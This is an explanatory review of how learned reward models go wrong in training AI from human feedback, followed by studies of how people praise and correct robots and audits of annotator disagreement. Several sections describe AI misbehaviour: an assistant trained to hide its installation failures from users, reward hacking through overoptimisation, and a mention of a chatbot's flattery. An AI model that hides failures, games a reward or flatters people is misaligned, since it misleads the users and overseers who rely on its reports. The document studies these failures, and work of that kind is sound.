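Many systems still assume partial return, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses how bad the results can be. Its example has three situations with rewards 0, −1 and M, which could describe a robot delivering parcels. The robot searches for a parcel, earning 0 and finding one with probability ε at each step. While holding a parcel, it earns −1 per step and can either keep holding it or deliver it. Delivering it earns M and sends the robot back to searching.

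Let M be 20 and ε be 1%. Suppose people like clips in which the robot has found a parcel, because they expect a delivery to follow. The reward model therefore gives holding a parcel a score of 1 instead of −1, but is otherwise correct. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average: 100 searching, one holding and one delivering. It earns 21 points according to the reward model, but its true reward is 19.

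| Policy | Average score per step | True average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Search, deliver, repeat | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Find one parcel and hold it forever | 1 | −1 |
| Never search | 0 | 0 |

A policy trained on this reward model picks up a parcel and never delivers it, which is the worst thing a policy can do here. The false reward for holding a parcel is only a twentieth of the reward for delivery, and any score above about 0.2 would have the same effect.

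Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing reward with value, where value is the future reward a situation leads to under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. Holding a parcel has a low reward but a high value, 18.6 points above searching. A reward model conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) · reward + β · value

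The reward model in the example has a degree of conflation, β, of about 10%, and about 6% would have been enough to cause the failure. Under Theorem 1, any β above zero gives the trained policy the worst possible result once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3, so a β of 10% means an M above 900. The example shows that the failure can start at a much smaller M.

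Theorems 2 and 3 show how ordinary reward learning could produce this error. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes partial return, and each comparison shows two single moves from the same situation. The reward at the shared starting point cancels, and only the difference in expected future reward remains. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, so β is 100%. If people's expectations are also accurate, the policy in the three-situation example fails whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 1%. The people in this case make no errors of judgment, so the failure comes entirely from the learner's model of how people choose.

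Two properties make an environment vulnerable. First, the policy must be unable to visit high-reward situations often. The robot, for example, can reach delivery only after another long search. Second, the policy must be able to stay in, or easily return to, some situations with low reward and high value. Marklund and colleagues have proved their result only for the three-situation example, and they doubt that real reward models are exact mixtures of reward and value.

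The paper cites a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. An agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could revisit the rung repeatedly but finish the level only once. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professionals treat this disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the reward model rewards each short success, the system could keep patients at one minute indefinitely, since a cured patient provides no more successes.

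Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, reached a milder conclusion about a similar mistake, in which people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. The learner then estimates the advantage of each action, which is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for any other. Using an exact advantage function as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

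The two results are compatible because the advantage subtracts the value of the situation in which the action starts. This makes it a form of potential shaping, in which the gains from leaving a situation and returning to it cancel. In the delivery example, holding the parcel for another step has an advantage of about −1.19, so a robot trained on the advantage would deliver. A reward equal to the value lacks this subtraction, so it rewards the robot again at every step. If two clips start in the same situation and the person's expectations are accurate, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices. The damage therefore depends partly on whether the learner attaches its reward to situations or to actions.

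Estimation errors can still make a learned advantage harmful when it is used as a reward. If the estimate is slightly too high around some loop in the environment, so that going round it earns a positive total, the best policy under that reward never finishes the task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy ends the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Treating the learned advantage as a reward gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, and the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75. Using the advantage as a reward was thus usually harmless in these tests, though all the simulated people chose by regret.

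The 2023 paper also notes that chatbot developers usually treat each reply as a complete task. The policy is then optimized to give the best reply to the current message, not to maximize the total score over a conversation, so it cannot gain reward by repeating a loop. An agent that accumulates learned rewards over hundreds of steps lacks this protection.

### Judging only what is visible

People's feedback can also be wrong because part of the behaviour is hidden from them. A ChatGPT user can press thumbs-up on an answer without having seen the web pages that the system consulted. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this case mathematically. Let G(h) be the total reward of a complete history h, and let B(h | o) be the probability that a person assigns to that history after observing o. The person scores what they see by its expected reward:

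(B·G)(o) = Σ B(h | o) · G(h)

B is a matrix with a row for each observation the person might make and a column for each possible history. The person compares two observations by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the reward they expect given each one. A standard learner ignores B and treats the feedback as if the person had seen the full history. With enough data, it assigns each history the reward the person expects based on what they observed of it.

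One example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose a successful quick installation is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Quick installations succeed half the time. A slow, careful installation always works, but the delay reduces its worth to 4. If the log contains no message, the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. The user therefore values an empty log at −1.5, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

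| What the assistant does | True average | Average as it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Careful installation | 4 | 4 |
| Quick installation, errors shown | 3 | 3 |
| Quick installation, errors hidden | 2 | 4.25 |
| No attempt | 0 | −1.5 |

Hiding failures looks slightly better to the user than avoiding them, so training on this feedback teaches the assistant to hide them. The user is already somewhat suspicious, but the careful installation would look best only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above one third.

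Lang and colleagues prove that when each history always produces the same observation, this kind of training can go wrong in only two ways. A policy's apparent performance minus its true performance equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This gap must be larger for a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but performs worse. Either the average overestimate has grown, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the average underestimate has shrunk, which they call overjustification. An assistant that hides errors is engaging in deceptive inflation. In their example of overjustification, a user who is too suspicious of silence trains the assistant to print long logs that the user would rather not read.

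The theorem treats the user's beliefs as fixed during training. If the user knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, the policy would on average appear as good as it is. Real users may grow more suspicious, but only after they discover a hidden failure.

Would it help if the learner knew exactly what people believe? It would remove the misspecification, but some ambiguity could remain. The feedback depends on G only through B·G, so the learner cannot detect any change G′ for which B·G′ is zero. These undetectable changes form the kernel of the matrix B. Some of them don't matter, because no reward function could produce them. Writing Γ for the matrix that adds up rewards along each history, the paper's Theorem 5.2 says that unlimited feedback determines G up to a constant and a member of the set

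ker B ∩ im Γ

which contains the undetectable changes that some reward function can produce.

In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the user thinks there is an 80% chance that it did not. The expected value is 10 if both kinds of success are worth 10, but also if success with normal messages is worth 0 and success with suppressed messages is worth 50. Even a learner with a perfect model of the user could infer the second set of values and train the assistant to suppress messages.

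Standard training chose the wrong policy in four small simulated cases, and a learner that knew the user's beliefs chose the right policy in three of them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had not determined which policy was right. They also prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in G. The practical obstacle is finding out what people believe about events they haven't seen, especially since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

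### How selection favours errors

Even if people see everything and the human model is right, a reward model trained on limited data will score some answers too high and others too low. The simplest way to see how these errors affect a policy is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose each answer's score is its real quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 answers has an average score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Its real quality is only half of that, about 1.8. The general rule, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws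 for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for this case, is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the errors had twice the standard deviation, the chosen answer would score 5.6 and have a real quality of 1.1. The errors average zero over all answers but above zero over the chosen ones.

These reward model errors differ from random mistakes in the labels because they repeat. A rater who compares the same two answers twice may correct an earlier slip, but a reward model gives an answer the same wrong score every time. Random label errors can therefore lead to fixed scoring errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

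Quality never falls in this example. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the winner would score 5.4 and have a real quality of 2.7. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall when they measured overoptimisation. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models, and its own score served as the measure of real quality. They described the strength of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 when n is 100. Real quality followed these curves:

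- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. The team chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak and reduced the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The stand-in always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no mistakes. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even when the feedback is correct, if the reward model learns imperfectly from it.

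Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can take a policy. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and limits the KL divergence to K, the average gain in real quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the proportion of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit applies because a policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer that appears in the data. With p at 1%, the data limit is 3.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and 3.9σ for 100,000. Optimising well beyond the point where K equals the logarithm brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

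The same ceiling applies when people make random mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and with enough data a policy can still come close to it. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation and also held for noisy labels. This is good evidence that random label errors alone do not change how quality grows with data. The theory gives no comparable result for systematic errors, because it assumes people prefer the better answer more often than not.

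### Extreme errors and mediocre answers

Selection does more harm when very large errors are fairly common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can make optimisation useless.

If an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an error, and both are standard normal, a score of 10 most likely means that each contributed 5, because two values of 5 are far more probable than a 10 and a 0. If instead the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 answers, while a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Almost every answer with a score of 10 then has ordinary quality and a large error. If a system accepts only answers above a threshold and keeps raising it, the average quality of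 the accepted answers falls back to that of unselected ones.

Developers usually try to prevent this with a KL penalty, which lowers a policy's score as the policy moves away from the original model. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can do almost nothing. In the example, errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers raises its average score by more than 10, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When real quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises real quality without limit.

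The danger depends partly on the optimization method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form for a class of moderately heavy tails, because the highest score among n samples can grow only as a power of ln n. That class excludes the 1/t³ example.

Kwa and colleagues then scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts with two openly available reward models and found that the scores mostly had light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average score, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Their search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it could have missed rare extremes.

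Light tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go mainly to mediocre answers with large positive errors. The paper gives the average quality under extreme selection as 0. It is actually closer to 1, because the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to reach a high score, but in either case average quality stops improving.

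Dependence of this kind can also make quality fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers have the higher average score, μ_c against μ_w, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, with standard deviation σ_w against σ_c. Choosing from a few answers helps, because right answers usually score higher. With many answers, the highest-scoring wrong one eventually overtakes the highest-scoring right one, at roughly

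n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the averages differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 90 answers. Raters who catch some false claims and are impressed by others could produce this pattern, because some wrong answers would score very low and others very high as a result of their labels.

### Why a low test error is no guarantee

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. Those comparisons mostly contain answers the original policy gives often, but optimisation can make a rare answer common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example with three possible answers and a reward model that gives 60% weight to real quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature.

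| Answer | How often the original policy gives it | Real quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If developers test this reward model on pairs of different answers from the original policy, it ranks 92% of them correctly, because most pairs consist of A and B. But the highest score belongs to C, the worst answer. Best-of-n sampling shows the effect building up:

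| Number of answers to choose from | Chance that C is among them | Average real quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first because the reward model correctly prefers A to B, then falls because C becomes more common. If the original policy gave C only once in 1,000 answers, the reward model's test accuracy would be 99.6%, but a policy trained to maximise the score would still always give C. The irrelevant feature might be flattery, which became a problem in GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in 2025.

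*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit on how much quality best-of-n can lose. The limit grows with the reward model's largest error, which an average over test comparisons can easily miss. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for best-of-n and similar methods, real quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. A developer who can measure real quality at a few values of n can therefore find roughly where to stop. The measurement has to come from a source that doesn't share the reward model's errors, so new ratings from people who cannot see a hidden failure would not be enough.

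## Experiments on how people teach robots and agents

All of these formulas make assumptions about how people decide what feedback to give. Researchers have tested some of the assumptions by watching people train robots and simulated agents. In several of these experiments, teachers reacted differently to the same behaviour depending on what they thought of the learner.

### Praise for improvement

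In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, praise and treats on the positive side, and "Do Nothing" at zero.

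The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour and told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described in its first two runs, but in the third run every dog took the detour. For the first step of that run, participants gave a mean score of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

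Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it cannot explain why one group in this experiment rewarded a step that the other two punished at the same point. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points, and the paper does not report how many people took part. Because participants heard an assessment of the dog before they started, the effect may come as much from that assessment as from what they saw.

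MacGlashan and colleagues interpret praise as meaning "better than before" and model it with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward the learner can expect from situation s if it follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows that policy. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), as the gain over the average action in that situation. Because this advantage is measured against the learner's current policy, even a mediocre action can deserve praise. The regret model uses the best possible policy as the baseline, so an advantage in that model can never be positive.

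Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The advantage of each route then depends on the dog's habits.

| What the dog usually does | V | Advantage of crossing green | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses green | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes the detour | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Takes the shortest route | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

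A trainer should praise a dog for taking the detour if it has been performing badly, but blame it if it has been performing well. Praise for the shortest route falls to zero as the dog comes to take it habitually, which would explain why trainers give less feedback over time.

The formula predicts a score of about zero for an alright dog that takes its usual detour, but participants gave this dog the lowest mean score. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve after two rounds of training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that praise depends on the learner's history, but weaker evidence that praise equals the advantage.

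### Using feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built this interpretation into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic system, one component, the actor, chooses actions. Another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected, which is an estimate of the advantage. COACH replaces the critic with a person. After the learner takes action a in situation s and receives feedback f, the policy's parameters θ change by

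Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often.

COACH's policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve, if the feedback on average equals Q(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in that situation. This amount can be V(s) but doesn't have to be, so COACH can tolerate a trainer who is equally strict about every action. The participants who punished the repeated detour may have been such trainers. The trainer still has to judge the learner's current policy by watching it, and may judge it wrongly.

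In a test on a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in under two minutes each. TAMER, which treats praise as an estimate of an action's worth, learned three of them. The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary users because one of the paper's authors trained the robot. One of TAMER's two failures also involved rewarding a long stretch of past behaviour, which TAMER does not allow.

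### When a learner treats praise as reward

A learner that maximizes praise can get stuck in a positive reward cycle, a loop like those that can make a learned advantage harmful. If a trainer gives a dog −2 for stepping off a path and +10 for stepping back onto it, the dog gains 8 points each time it does both. MacGlashan and colleagues report that earlier experiments that treated human feedback as a reward often produced such cycles. The trainers evidently praised a recovery more than they penalized the lapse before it.

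TAMER avoids these cycles by choosing the action with the highest estimated worth at each moment, without adding up future praise. However, praising a behaviour can make TAMER unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues consistently produced this effect in a robot. They trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid button presses that the program added together. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single press of the praise button it drove forward.

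A small amount of praise can lower a high estimate. If staying still had an estimated worth of 5 and driving forward 4, a single press worth 1 would lower the first estimate, possibly below 4. The trainer meant "keep doing that", but had less reason to be enthusiastic because the robot was already doing it. Under COACH, any praise for staying still would have strengthened the behaviour.

### What silence means

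Teachers often give no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this can be as informative as praise or blame if the learner knows the teacher's habits. For example, a dog trainer who gives treats and rarely scolds shows disapproval by withholding a treat, while one who only scolds shows approval by doing nothing.

Their model uses three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then

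- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong action

The table shows how common each strategy was in 227 sessions from two online studies. The last column is a worked example in which the trainer misjudges one action in ten, half of all actions are correct, and each type of silence has a probability of either 10% or 90%.

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Sessions | Chance that an action met with silence was correct |
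|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | 93 | 50% |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 | 18% |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 82% |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 50% |

Many programs record a trainer's silence as zero, halfway between praise and punishment. This is a systematic error for trainers who used the most common strategy in these studies, because their silence usually meant that the action was wrong. Recording silence as zero also makes reward cycles more likely, because if a trainer never punishes, any loop that contains a praised step has a positive total reward.

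Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms, SABL, which takes the trainer's strategy into account, and I-SABL, which infers that strategy during training. Both learned from less feedback than algorithms that convert feedback into numbers. The earlier paper *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reported that interpreting silence correctly could speed up learning significantly.

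The right interpretation depends on who is teaching. Loftin, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Something from Nothing* that the first two studies recruited participants from a game design class, a computer science mailing list and online dog-training communities. In the first study, people with no experience of training dogs tended to use the balanced strategy, while those with some experience tended to focus on rewards. A third study recruited 211 workers on Mechanical Turk, who used the balanced strategy in 86% of sessions, compared with 41% in the first two studies.

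The third study tested whether people avoid punishing a learner because it looks like a dog. The learner appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, but the share of balanced sessions stayed between 83% and 88%. The learner's appearance therefore seems to have mattered much less than where the participants were recruited. However, the Mechanical Turk workers also earned a bonus if the learner got more than 90% of cases right, which may have encouraged them to give more feedback.

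Strategies can also change within a session. In the first study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused ended as balanced, often as the learner improved. A program that had correctly learned to treat silence as disapproval would then misinterpret it.

### Praise for actions that are nearly right

I-SABL assumes that trainers praise only the best action, apart from occasional mistakes. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, point out that people often don't know which action is best. In poker, for example, a poor move can win a large pot and earn praise. In their model, the chance of praise falls gradually as the action a moves away from the trainer's preferred action λ:

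P(praise) = μ₊ · exp(−(a − λ)² / (2σ²))

Here μ₊ is the chance of praise for the preferred action, and σ measures how tolerant the trainer is. If μ₊ is 90% and σ is 1, an action one step away from the preferred one earns praise 55% of the time, and an action two steps away 12% of the time.

He and colleagues tested the model with 40 students who taught a system to set a lamp to their preferred brightness for reading, watching videos and talking. The lamp had ten levels, and students could give positive, negative or no feedback on each. The new algorithm learned each preference in an average of 6.0 steps, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL. It was also faster than letting students set the lamp themselves, which took 7.9 steps, because students who found the light too bright tended to switch to a very dark setting and then work their way back. The algorithm also outperformed I-SABL when 40 people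 trained a virtual dog to catch rats.

These results do not directly measure how often people praised second-best actions. The algorithm may be fast partly because it assumes that neighbouring brightness levels are about equally good, which lets it learn about several levels from one response.

The model also conflicts with the explanation that praise means "better than before". In the model, praise depends only on how close an action is to the preferred one, so it predicts the same response to the virtual dog's detour whatever the dog did earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's responses did depend on the dog's earlier behavior. Both effects could still occur together, with people praising near misses early in training and becoming stricter as the learner improves.

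### Correcting good and bad robots

Physical corrections also depend on what people expect. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people from a university community supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each participant watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time to redirect it.

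The study varied two properties of the robot, with 10 people in each of the six combinations. A competent robot was programmed to succeed in 75% of attempts if nobody intervened, and an incompetent one in 25%. The robot's movements were predictable, legible or illegible. Predictable movements took a short, efficient path. Legible ones exaggerated the direction of travel so that an observer could guess the target early, and illegible ones headed towards the wrong targets first.

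The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that each success would increase their pay. In fact, the robot followed preset paths and learned nothing, and everyone received the maximum payment. The researchers revealed this afterwards. The deception kept each robot's competence constant, so differences in people's corrections could not come from how well they had taught it.

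The team expected people to trust the competent robot and overlook its mistakes. The opposite happened.

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Time before the first correction, predictable movements | 14.3 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Time before the first correction, legible movements | 14.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

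The incompetent robot would have failed in 48 of its 64 attempts without intervention, so its supervisors missed about five failures. A learner that treats silence as approval would record each of these as a success. The competent robot's supervisors missed fewer than one failure each on average, but interrupted nearly five attempts that would have succeeded. Legibility had no significant effect on either type of mistake.

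Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt, but they did not test this explanation. Fatigue could also explain the result, because the incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections. However, participants missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what fatigue would produce. The differences between the robots also remained when the team excluded the first 32 attempts.

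The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on missed and unnecessary corrections. The timing tests treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the statistical significance of the results. The rate of unnecessary corrections also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for the competent robot, so a few very cautious people may account for much of the average.

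Many learning methods assume that people trade off accuracy against effort when they correct a robot. In this study, corrections that took more effort tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak, so effort poorly predicts how accurately someone has placed the arm. For the incompetent robot, the correlation was significantly weaker with legible movements than with predictable ones.

### When feedback arrives

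Feedback on a moving robot usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event that prompted it, according to W. Bradley Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis, which MacGlashan and colleagues cite. Their wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would have made between 6 and 24 more before the feedback arrived. A program that applied the feedback to the latest decision would consistently reward or punish the wrong one.

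The two algorithms in the robot test handled the delay differently. TAMER spread each piece of feedback evenly over the decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. COACH gave the most weight to the decision made 0.2 seconds earlier and less to older ones, halving the weight about every 0.45 seconds for ordinary praise or blame. Both methods correct for a typical reaction time but cannot detect when someone has hesitated.

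Physical corrections can come much later, because people may wait to see whether the robot will fail. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, asked whether the timing of a correction is informative. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who had supervised the same shape-placing task. They trained a neural network to predict when someone would step in, based on features of the robot's movement such as how directly it was heading for the correct hole. They then used Bayes' rule to infer which hole was correct from when the person stepped in. For example, an intervention is evidence for the red hole if people would be likely to step in at that moment when red is correct, but not when blue is correct.

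At the start of a correction, the researchers could infer the goal more accurately from timing, the point where the person grabbed the arm and the direction of the first push than from the grab point and push direction alone. This advantage disappeared when they included corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path, because by then people were usually grabbing the arm close to the right hole. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because the release point was already very near the goal. The researchers think timing could be more useful in tasks where the goal is harder to infer from the end point.

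Most people waited until late in the movement to correct the robot. In a follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found only 876 corrections in the first 90% of the robot's planned path. They used these corrections to compare two models of how a person's opinion of the robot changes before they intervene, one in which it falls steadily and one in which it first rises and then drops. The steady-decline model better predicted when people would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.1 in one comparison. It worked about equally well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Both studies analysed recorded corrections, so neither tested whether a robot that used timing would need fewer corrections.

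A late intervention can be less useful for teaching. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a car that drifts off the road. If the supervisor takes over just before the car hits a tree, the system learns how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the road. In their tests with a simulated humanoid robot, a program played the supervisor. With the same amount of training data, the robot earned an average reward of 4,165 when it learned from prompt interventions, 3,714 with moderate delays and 3,343 with long ones.

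Zhu and colleagues also used human supervisors in a driving simulator. The supervisors sometimes reacted too slowly, or waited to see whether the car would recover and took over too late to prevent a crash. On a simulated highway, a learning method that assumed prompt interventions crashed or left the road in every test run. A system that simply imitated the supervisors failed in 85% of runs. The team's method, which asks supervisors to rate how late they were on a four-point scale, failed in 34%. Some of this gain came from extra data from driving without a supervisor. When those data were left out, the method failed in 50% of runs.

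Researchers disagree somewhat about whether people become slower or quicker to intervene as a robot improves. Zhu and colleagues suggest that supervisors trust a better system to recover from small mistakes, and so leave it alone for longer. But the 60-person study found that people stepped in sooner when the robot was competent. Neither experiment settles the question, because the robot arm never improved during a session, and in the driving tests the researchers set later and later targets for intervention as training went on.

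None of these experiments involved a language model, and the tasks were much simpler than judging an essay or medical advice. Participants supervised the robot arm for about an hour, whereas people's expectations of a chatbot may rise over months of use. To test whether rising expectations change what a thumbs-up means, researchers would need to show the same answer to people who have had different experiences with the chatbot.

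## Audits of preference datasets

When several paid annotators label the same pair of chatbot answers, or one annotator labels it twice, the labels often conflict. Two annotators who disagree may both be reporting their preferences correctly, but if one annotator chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday, at least one of those labels is a poor guide to any lasting preference. Neither kind of conflict can be seen in a dataset with one label per pair, so researchers have audited the few datasets that contain repeated labels.

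### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets built mostly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers and rated one as slightly or significantly better, or the two as tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The paper treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference.

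| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so two strong opposite preferences count far more than a slight preference against a tie. HelpSteer2's public release had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. Anyone who studies only the public release will underestimate how often HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed.

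Experts disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 comparisons. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons on average, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (kappa of 0.503) than on daily life (0.371) or the arts (0.348).

The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how accurately a model can predict these labels, but the limit may be higher. A model can always predict the more popular answer, whereas two experts disagree whenever only one of them chooses it. If 83% of experts favoured the same answer on every pair, two of them would agree about 71% of the time, but the model would be right 83% of the time. The limit is as low as 71% only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

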